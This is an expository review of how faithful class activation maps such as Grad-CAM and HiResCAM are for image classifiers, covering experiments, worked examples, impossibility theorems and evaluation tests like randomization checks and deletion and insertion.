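One theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The weights that connect the lower half of the feature maps to the output are zero, and all other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at every position has a lower bound that is positive wherever the image is not black. This bound increases with the brightness of the image patch under that position, and is the same for equally bright patches in the upper and lower halves. In such a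 network, Grad-CAM therefore highlights, on average, every part of the image that is not black, even parts that cannot affect the output.

This result depends largely on the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. In a random network, the weight of a feature map is as likely to be negative as positive, so the values before the ReLU average zero over many networks. The ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the average positive. A given cell of the blind half is still dark in about half of random networks. The theorem also does not cover trained networks, so the experiment matters more.

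Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, then fixed all weights from the lowest nine rows of cells to the next layer at zero. The upper five rows still depend on pixels some way below them, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 percent of the image, could not affect any score. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5 percent of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the cut. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.0 percent of the images, compared with 90.4 percent without the cut. The researchers attribute the small loss to photographers' habit of centring their subjects.

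They then made two sets of 100 test images, one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. Every image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in or near the bottom, mostly within the blind zone. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the upper 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the lowest 54 rows of another. This leaves a seam, so for the second, STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal on top of another and cropped the results to fit. Both sets are demanding because the filters that respond to the upper animal are likely to respond to the lower one too.

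The table shows how much of each map lay in the blind zone, averaged over each image set. It includes two methods not yet described. XGrad-CAM gives more weight to gradients in cells with high activations, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights whose map, used as a mask on the image, keeps the score highest.

| Method | STACK-MIX (%) | STACK-GEN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
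| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

To calculate these percentages, Taimeskhanov and colleagues squared the values of the map, added them up and took the square root, once for the blind zone and once for the whole image, then divided the first result by the second. The percentages are therefore not shares of the total heat. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49 percent, although only 24 percent of its heat would lie in the blind zone. Grad-CAM scored about 22 percent, well below a uniform map, but it still put heat where there should have been none. The results varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13 points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. Eigen-CAM scored slightly higher than a uniform map. It does not use the later layers, so the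 cut could affect its choice of weights only through training.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also failed, although they do not use gradients. The cause must therefore be that each method gives every feature map a single weight, however it computes that weight.

HiResCAM gives zero here because a cell cut off from the output has a derivative of exactly zero, and HiResCAM multiplies the cell by that derivative. HiResCAM's guarantee does not explain the zero, because the guarantee does not apply to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after the feature maps.

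A different, earlier test had led to the same conclusion. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own output, so the score for the top left photograph could not depend on the other three. The bottom right photograph showed the same class as the top left one, and in tests with VGG-19 and ResNet-152, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted both. Layer-CAM, which does not average the gradients, did not have this problem, and neither did Input × Gradient, which amounts to HiResCAM when applied to the last feature maps.

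Rao and colleagues concede that ordinary networks are not divided like this. They tried a milder version, in which neighbouring photographs could influence each other near their borders, and got similar results. This test and the VGG experiment show that the failure occurs in networks that classify photographs well, but not how often it misleads users of ordinary networks.

### Networks in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree

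Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients does no harm in many popular networks. If a network has only global average pooling and one linear layer after its last feature maps, the gradients are equal at every position within a feature map, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map. Draelos and Carin prove this and list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet therefore doesn't change the map.

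Recent measurements fit this account. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) compared explanation methods on ImageNet photographs. At the lowest of three thresholds, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps both had an average overlap of 38.76 percent with the box around the object. When the researchers removed the highlighted pixels, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.0001.

They also tested face recognition networks, which do not pool their last feature maps but pass every cell on separately. For these networks, averaging did make a difference. The networks had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and the researchers gradually removed from one photograph the pixels that a map ranked highest. If a map marks the right pixels, accuracy should fall quickly. With one network and a set of frontal and profile photographs, accuracy throughout the removal averaged 74.9 percent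 for Grad-CAM and 59.3 percent for a version that multiplies cell by cell. The cell-by-cell version did better in all 24 combinations of network and test condition, and also when the researchers put pixels back instead of removing them.

Agreement between the methods depends on whether the later layers treat the cells of the feature map alike, but researchers sometimes give the wrong reason for it. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both methods to malware files drawn as images, whose content nobody can recognize by eye. The maps were nearly identical, and the paper attributes this to the small size of the last feature maps, seven by seven cells. But the feature map in the worked example has only two by two cells, and the methods disagree completely.

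*Beyond Occlusion* (2025), which tested several methods on microscope images of prostate tissue, reports a result that looks unfavourable to HiResCAM. CAM and Grad-CAM++ performed better than HiResCAM when large parts of the images were removed. A pathologist who examined 87 slides also found many more false positives in the HiResCAM maps than in the CAM maps, though this judgement concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. CAM and HiResCAM should coincide at the last layer of a network with global average pooling. They differed here, so at least one condition for agreement was evidently not met, and the result provides little evidence about how the methods compare on a standard ResNet.

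The agreement also ends when a user moves to an earlier layer to get a finer map. More convolutions and ReLUs then separate that layer from the output, so the derivative again varies from cell to cell. Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was poor at locating the right photograph in a grid of photographs, except at the last few layers. They attribute this partly to the early feature maps, which locate objects poorly themselves.

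### A cell depends on more than the square drawn for it

Even an exact breakdown by cells can mislead, because people read a heatmap in terms of pixels. HiResCAM's maps of the partly blind VGG network were blank over the lowest 136 rows of pixels, or 61 percent of the image, although the network was blind to only the lowest 24 percent. Pixels in the other 82 blank rows could affect the score, but the maps could never show their effect.

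The mismatch follows from the size of the receptive fields. The heatmap shows each cell as a block of 16 by 16 pixels, but the 13 convolutions with filters three pixels wide and four rounds of pooling before the last feature maps give each cell a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, most of the image. The fifth row of cells, the lowest that was still connected, appears on the heatmap at pixel rows 65 to 80. Its receptive field extends down to row 170, and the blind zone begins at row 171.

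HiResCAM's map was therefore correct for the cells but incomplete for the pixels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the excess blank area as a separate defect of the method. This defect matters under the stricter standard that a map should also mark every region that substantially influences the output. It is unknown how much the pixels in those 82 rows influenced the score, because a receptive field only limits which pixels a cell can depend on.

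Zhang and Günther tried to find out which pixels a cell in the last feature maps depends on. They changed the image in up to 500 small steps to push the cell's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a shallow face recognition network, cells mostly depended on the areas beneath them. In two deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face, so a heatmap could highlight the forehead when the network was responding to the nose.

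Zhang and Günther conclude that class activation maps of deep networks are unreliable, but they support this general claim with only a few pictures. Their procedure also follows gradients, so it finds the pixels that change a cell most efficiently, which may not be the ones that produced its current value.

A related experiment does not depend on judging pictures. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that recognize birds by comparing the cells of an image with learned examples of parts, and that explain the answer with a box around the best match. The researchers altered only pixels outside the box. In one example, this reduced the strength of the match by 75 percent, so the match also depended on pixels outside the box. The researchers chose the alterations to weaken the match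 as much as possible, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The boxes were more reliable with VGG-16, which the researchers attributed to its narrower receptive fields.

In ordinary classifiers, too, information about an object reaches cells outside it. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the last layer of trained ImageNet networks to each cell separately, so that every cell made its own prediction. In an EfficientNet, at least one cell outside the box around the object predicted the object's class in 55.3 percent of images. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 24.6 percent, although the background pixels had not changed. For ResNet-50, it fell only from 34.5 to 28.7 percent. Karjauv advises caution because covering an object produces an unnatural image, which can itself change the predictions. For some classes, covering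 the object increased the number of background cells that predicted the class.

This effect occurs even in networks with global average pooling, where the breakdown by cells is exact. A highlighted cell in the sky beside a bird may mean that the network uses the sky, or that the cell's receptive field includes the bird, and the map doesn't show which. Covering the bird and then the sky would help to distinguish the two, within the limits that Karjauv describes.

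The spread is not always large enough to spoil a map. Rao and colleagues took pixel-level saliency maps, which trace the score back to the image, and smoothed them with a wide blur. On VGG-19, the smoothed maps tended to locate the right photograph well in the same grids where Grad-CAM's last-layer maps did. The correlation between the two sets of localization scores rose from 0.3 before smoothing to 0.78 after. They suggest that cells may draw mainly on a limited part of their receptive fields. If so, a cell's position on the map would be a fair guide to the general area of the evidence, though not to its edges.

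Some recent methods sharpen the edges of a class activation map by adding information from another model, such as SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines objects. Eshghi and colleagues note that the refined map then partly reflects what SAM has learned about objects. If the classifier used only a dog's ear and SAM extends the highlighted area to the whole dog, the map has a clean outline but includes places the classifier did not use.

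## Why knowing where does not tell what or why

Suppose a map correctly highlights a dog's ear as the only part of the image the classifier used. The user still does not know how changing the ear would change the score, which property of the ear mattered, or whether the ear would matter without the rest of the image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object that researchers use saliency maps to answer "why" questions but too rarely test the answers. In their example, a heatmap on a cat's ears leads people to conclude that ears matter most when the network recognizes a cat. They recommend turning such an impression into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

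### Contribution, sensitivity and removal

There are at least three ways to measure how much a location matters to a score. Its contribution is the part of the score that comes from it. Its sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes when its values change slightly. Its removal effect is how much the score falls when its values are set to zero.

Take a network that computes its score for "dog" from four cells, with activations of 4 for the head, 3 for the tail, 0.2 for the ear and 2 for the paw:

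```
score = max(head, tail) + 5 × ear + paw = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7
```

The maximum works like max pooling.

| Cell | Activation | Contribution | Sensitivity | Fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Paw | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The head has the largest contribution, the ear the highest sensitivity, and the paw the largest effect when removed. Removing the head lowers the score by only 1 point because the tail compensates, and removing the tail alone doesn't lower it at all. Removing both lowers it by 4 points, so a tester who removes one cell at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

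Even "contribution" has more than one reasonable definition when the score is not a plain sum. In the table, the head gets all 4 points of the maximum. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each input adds when the inputs are added one at a time, over every possible order. The head adds 4 if it comes before the tail and 1 if it comes after, so its share is 2.5, and the tail's is 1.5. SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods, is based on these values.

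In a network with global average pooling, the score is a sum over the cells of the last feature maps, so a cell's contribution equals the drop in score when it is removed. Sensitivity still differs, because the score has the same derivative with respect to every cell of a feature map, including cells with an activation of zero. In other networks, the variants of CAM mix these three quantities. Grad-CAM multiplies an average sensitivity by an activation. Ablation-CAM measures the effect of removing a whole feature map rather than a single location.

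### Texture or shape

The outline and fur of a cat's ear are in the same place. Suppose two networks have the same two feature maps, one for pointed outlines and one for striped fur. On a photograph of a tabby cat, both maps have an activation of 2 in the cell over the ear and 0 everywhere else. For the class "cat", network A gives the outline map a weight of 1 and the fur map a weight of 0, while network B does the reverse.

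Both networks produce the same class activation map, with a 2 over the ear, and both maps are exact. Repainting the ear in plain black fur leaves A's score unchanged but reduces B's to zero. A user who wants to classify black cats needs to know which network they have, but can't learn this from the map.

The information is lost when CAM adds up the feature maps. The cell's two values are 2 and 0 in network A and 0 and 2 in network B, so both sum to 2. A finer grid would not recover the difference, and neither would covering the ear with a grey square, because that hides the outline and the fur together. A useful test has to change either the outline or the fur and leave the other as it was.

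### Two patches that have to match

In the next case, the evidence is in the relation between two patches. Each image has one patch on the left and one on the right, each either striped (+1) or plain (−1), and all four combinations are equally common. The network has to decide whether the patches match. Neither patch alone carries information about the class, because a striped patch on either side is as common in matching images as in non-matching ones. Multiplying the two values solves the task, since the product is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

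Compare this with a network that merely counts stripes:

```
matching network:   score = left × right
stripe counter:     score = (left + right) / 2
```

On an image with two striped patches, both networks output 1. Measured against the average image, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both networks, so the two heatmaps are identical. On two plain patches, the matching network still outputs 1, while the stripe counter outputs −1. Someone who saw only the heatmap for the striped image might conclude that stripes count as evidence for a match, which is true only of the stripe counter.

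Removing a patch can distinguish the two networks. Replacing one striped patch with a neutral 0 lowers the matching network's score from 1 to 0, and the stripe counter's from 1 to 0.5. In the matching network, the drops from removing each patch separately add up to 2, but removing both at once lowers the score by only 1. When separate effects do not add up to the joint effect, the inputs interact, and no list of one value per place can fully describe their effects.

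A network with global average pooling has to compare the two patches in the layers that produce its last feature maps. Its score is a sum over cells, and a sum of one term for the left patch and one for the right cannot solve the task, because the scores of the two matching images would add up to the same total as the scores of the two non-matching ones. Some cells must therefore have receptive fields that include both patches. CAM highlights those cells, which may lie over either patch or over the empty space between them.

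### Noise that the network subtracts

An input can also help a network without containing any information about the class. Suppose input 1 is a signal plus noise and input 2 is the same noise alone. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. The best rule subtracts input 2 from input 1, which recovers the signal exactly. An input like input 2, which helps only by cancelling noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

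*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) used this example to warn against a common practice in brain research, where researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states and took large weights as a sign that the corresponding part of the brain was involved. Input 2 might be a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier has weights of 1 and −1, so the heartbeat sensor looks as important as the one that picks up the brain signal.

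The uninformative input can even have the larger weight. In a second example, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and the same average in channel 2. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone has one of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. According to the paper, a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could damage the wrong area and miss the right one. Similarly, if a classifier subtracts the brain activity before a stimulus from the activity after it, its weights may suggest that the brain responded before the stimulus.

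These weights are the gradients of a linear model, so a gradient map has the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the importance that a range of methods give to a suppressor whose noise is correlated with the noise in the informative input. For a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, its formulas give the suppressor a weight as large as that of the informative input, with the opposite sign. If importance is the rise in error after removing an input, the suppressor gets 0.25 and the informative input 1.02. SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one) also give the suppressor nonzero importance.

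These methods correctly show that the model reads input 2 and does worse without it, but it is a mistake to infer that input 2 contains information about the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most uses of such maps depend on this inference. They propose that a method should, at minimum, mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the class, which they call the statistical association property. In one of their examples, a hiring model gives a large weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be doing the opposite by using the attribute to remove its influence on the other inputs.

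The requirement has its own drawback. In the matching task, neither patch by itself is associated with the class, so a method that met the requirement would have to highlight neither, even though the class depends only on them. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues more generally that judging an input's importance requires knowing the causal relationships among the inputs and the class, as well as looking at each input separately.

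Class activation maps can hide a suppressor or display it as support. For example, if one cell contains a signal plus noise and another contains the same noise alone, with activations of 4 and 3 and weights of 1 and −1, HiResCAM gives 4 and −3, and ReLU leaves only the 4. In a second image with the same noise but no signal, both activations are 3 and the score is 0, but the map still has a 3 in the first cell. After rescaling, the two maps are identical. With positive weights, as in the second neuroimaging example, the map highlights the suppressor's cell as evidence for the class. In photographs, lighting may act as a suppressor. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes how a network could use the background to correct for lighting and so detect an object better.

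*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods mark suppressors in simulated data. It is uncertain how often they do so in practice. The paper describes the practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

An experiment on photographs suggests that suppressors may not be the main problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. For one group of networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images. For a second group, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and for a third it never appeared. The first group learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier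 separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the animal. The second group scored about 0.89 with or without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues then applied five pixel-level explanation methods to test images. All five highlighted the watermark for all three groups. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how much importance the area received, while whether the watermark had depended on the animal during training explained at most 3 percent. Some of the highlighting may be justified for the third group, whose accuracy fell slightly when the unfamiliar watermark appeared, but it is harder to justify for the second. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The experiment did not include class activation maps, whose coarser grids may respond less to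 edges, so the percentages do not carry over to them.

The available repairs use the data as well as the model. A method called Pattern, from the neuroimaging paper, replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. In the second neuroimaging example, channel 2 has a covariance of −0.30 with channel 1 and a variance of 0.15 within each class. With weights of 1 and 2, its covariance with the output is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, so Pattern gives the suppressor a value of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to non-linear models by fitting a linear model around each input and converting its weights in a similar way. On a benchmark with known answers, this marked fewer uninformative inputs than other methods. But such a map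 shows which inputs vary with the output, so it can leave out an input that the network needs.

### The impossibility theorems, premise by premise

These cases are single examples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit on what importance values can reveal about a model. The argument has four premises:

1. The method is complete, which means that the importance values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of reference inputs.
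2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of simpler functions, its importance values are the sums of theirs.
3. The range of possible models is rich enough to include functions that change direction several times. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
4. The user wants to know how the model behaves close to the input, and at least some of the reference inputs lie farther away.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two premises. In the worst case, no rule based on the importance values does better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in one input would raise the score. A rule that is right for 90 percent of the models where the answer is yes can be wrong for 90 percent of those where the answer is no.

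One input is enough to see why. Let the input be 2 and the reference input 0, and compare two models:

```
model A:  score = x
model B:  score = 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x
```

Both models give 0 at the reference and 2 at the input, so completeness requires an importance of 2 for both. Yet a small increase in the input raises A's score and lowers B's. The importance value depends only on the two endpoints, so the model's score can vary in any way between them. Linearity helps extend the argument to many inputs, because we can build larger models by adding functions like these.

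The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is the right answer for very small changes, though not necessarily for larger ones. The theorem does not apply to linear models either, because their slope is the same everywhere, which violates the third premise. It proves that misleading models exist for every complete and linear method, but not that they are common among trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question first and then answer it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

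Class activation maps generally do not meet all the premises. Here the inputs are the cells of the last feature maps, and the reference is a set of empty feature maps. In a network with global average pooling, CAM's values are complete and linear once divided by the number of cells, but the rest of the model is only a weighted sum, which is not rich enough to meet the third premise. In a network with several fully connected layers, the rest of the model can be rich enough, but neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is complete.

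This does not prevent the same confusion from arising between the pixels and the cells. Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value of 1. Network A computes the feature map ReLU(x), network B computes ReLU(2 − x), and both give it a weight of 1. The feature map, the score and the CAM are all 1 in both networks. Brightening the pixel to 1.1 raises A's score to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. A hot cell therefore does not show whether more of what is in that part of the image would make the class more or less likely.

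Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related limit on rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*, with a computer-checked proof. If two inputs are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from the other, no ranking of importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The order of the two inputs is then arbitrary. This matters wherever inputs largely duplicate one another, as neighbouring pixels often do. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over several models.

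### Maps that barely change with the class

Rudin's two maps of one dog, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", looked essentially alike. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how often this happens. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks and kept those the network classified correctly. For each one, they computed a map for the most likely class and another for the second most likely, then compared the top 5 percent of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half.

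| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Layer-CAM | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Score-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Ablation-CAM | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| CASE | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Every method passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, which supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach DenseNet-201's final layer. When they switched to the normalization layer that holds all 1,920, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

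A map can fail this test and still be faithful. In a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer, so overlapping maps mean that both classes draw support from the same places. This is expected when the two most likely classes are two breeds of dog, and the test does not separate such pairs from unrelated ones. The map correctly shows where the support lies, but it cannot explain why one class scored higher.

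CASE, the method that the paper proposes, removes what a class shares with the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It takes the gradient of the class score and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of those three classes. For an example with only one rival class, suppose that "husky" has weights of 3 for a feature map that responds to dogs' heads and 1 for one that responds to a marking in the fur, while "malamute" has weights of 3 and −1. The head dominates Grad-CAM's maps for both classes. CASE changes the weights for "husky" to 0.6 and 1.8, so the marking counts three times as much as the head. Finer-CAM would use weights of 0 and 2, so the head would not contribute to the map.

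Maps that separate the classes better do not necessarily mark the pixels that most affect the network's confidence. On ResNet-50, removing the top 5 percent of pixels lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 14.1 percentage points for CASE and 13.6 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant. On VGG-19, the average drop was 13.2 points for CASE, smaller than the 14.7 for Score-CAM and 15.4 for Layer-CAM. Williamson and colleagues suggest that evidence shared between classes can support the network's confidence more than the evidence that distinguishes them. In the example, a husky's head may raise the score more than the marking does, even though the marking distinguishes a husky from a malamute.

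### Putting a name to the place

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that another method can identify the feature at the place a heatmap highlights. One way is to collect sample images for each feature map, as Achtibat and colleagues did for the network that estimated people's ages. For the tabby cat, this would show that network A's score comes from a feature map for pointed outlines and network B's from one for striped fur.

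Eshghi and colleagues describe a newer approach, class activation maps for CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The user types a phrase, and the heatmap shows which parts of the image support the match. Users can search for features that were never among a classifier's classes, but the result depends on the wording of the phrase and on what CLIP learned from its training data.

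A CLIP map explains CLIP's score, not the score of another classifier. For the tabby cat, the phrases "pointed ear" and "striped fur" could both produce heat over the ear, whichever of the two features the classifier had used. Naming the classifier's own feature maps gives better evidence, because each name refers to part of that classifier's calculation, and a researcher can set that feature map to zero and see how the score changes. The name is still an interpretation of sample images, which may share more than one property.

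Even a correct name for a feature does not explain what the feature does. If a feature map with a large weight responds to lighting, the network may have learned that one class tends to appear in brighter photographs, or it may be correcting the other feature maps for brightness. To tell which, a researcher has to check whether brightness differs between the classes in the training data.

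## How the faithfulness of a map is tested

Naming the feature at a highlighted place is only useful if the map is right about the place. For a network with global average pooling and a single linear layer, a proof guarantees that the map is right for the cells of the last feature maps. In most other cases, researchers don't know what the correct map would look like, so they have to test by experiment whether a map behaves as a faithful one should. For example, it should depend on what the network has learned, and removing the pixels it highlights should change the output. Many studies also compare maps with an expert's outline, although a faithful map need not match one.

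### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects by marking sharp changes in brightness and uses no network. They devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the network. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gave the same map of a CT scan for a network trained on the real diagnoses and one trained on randomly assigned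 diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passed their tests. Its maps changed as they randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and its maps of handwritten digits became more broken up after training on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level map to produce a sharper one, failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. The failure comes from the pixel-level part, guided backpropagation, which computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that this procedure partly reconstructs the image.

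Whether a map has "changed" depends on the measure of similarity. After several layers had been randomized, the maps of Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the bird, but the signs of their values no longer matched the original. The rank correlation with the original map was therefore high for absolute values and close to zero for signed ones. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and is 1 for identical images. By this index, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

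Changing the criterion for passing can change whether a method passes. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared maps of chest X-rays before and after randomization. A method passed if its maps from before and after were, on average, less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. Guided Grad-CAM passed by this criterion, as did Grad-CAM.

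The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that if a picture contains only a digit on an empty background, the correct map may highlight the digit for both a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one responds to. In one task, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this version of the test. Yona and Greenfeld did not try Grad-CAM, and their evidence is mainly example maps.

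Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomization conflicts with another kind of test. When they replaced the highlighted patches with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse under randomization. One reason is that SSIM depends partly on how two maps vary together, so two unrelated maps of random noise get a very low similarity, which the randomization test counts as a good result. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, which helps maps based on them pass.

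The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so large activations there still tend to dominate the output. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and random weights feed both groups into one neuron. By Binder and colleagues' formula, there is at most about a 3 percent chance that both groups raise the neuron's value and the group with smaller activations raises it more. A faithful map should therefore still somewhat resemble the map from before randomization. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

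Passing such a test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful. A program that ignored the image and drew fresh noise for every network would pass. Grad-CAM passed the original test, yet the experiment with the partly blind VGG-16 showed that it also highlights parts of an image that a network cannot use. Failing can be more informative. Eigen-CAM fails when the layers after the feature maps are scrambled because it does not use those layers, so its map cannot explain what they do.

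### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion test whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output most. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the versions now in common use. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important on the map and records the class probability after each step. If the map ranks the right pixels first, the probability falls early and the area under the probability curve is small. For insertion, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a large area is better.

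Suppose an image has four patches that show a dog's head, its tail, its paw and some grass. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 for a blank image. The probability rises by 0.6 if the head, the tail or both are visible, and by 0.2 if the paw is visible. The grass has no effect. Map A ranks the patches head, tail, paw, grass, and map B ranks them head, paw, tail, grass.

| Share of patches removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
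|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

A poor map that ranks the grass first, then the paw, head and tail, does worse on both tests, with areas of 0.70 for deletion and 0.45 for insertion. Of the two good maps, map A does better on deletion, because removing the head and tail together takes away most of the evidence. Map B does better on insertion, because the head and paw are enough to restore the full probability, and the tail adds nothing once the head is visible.

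A map's shape also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps score better on deletion, while coarser, more spread-out maps score better on insertion because each step restores more secondary evidence. The paper favors deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image. Elisha and colleagues point out that neither test shows why a network chose one class over a similar one, because both follow the score of a single class.

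Petsiuk and colleagues measured an average deletion area of 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.677 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Their own method, RISE, did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave a high class probability. It therefore measures importance much as the tests do, which may give it an advantage.

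The main flaw of both tests is that they run the network on images unlike any it saw in training. A convolutional network needs a number for every pixel, so the tester must replace each removed pixel with something, and the replacement can itself affect the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, but use a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

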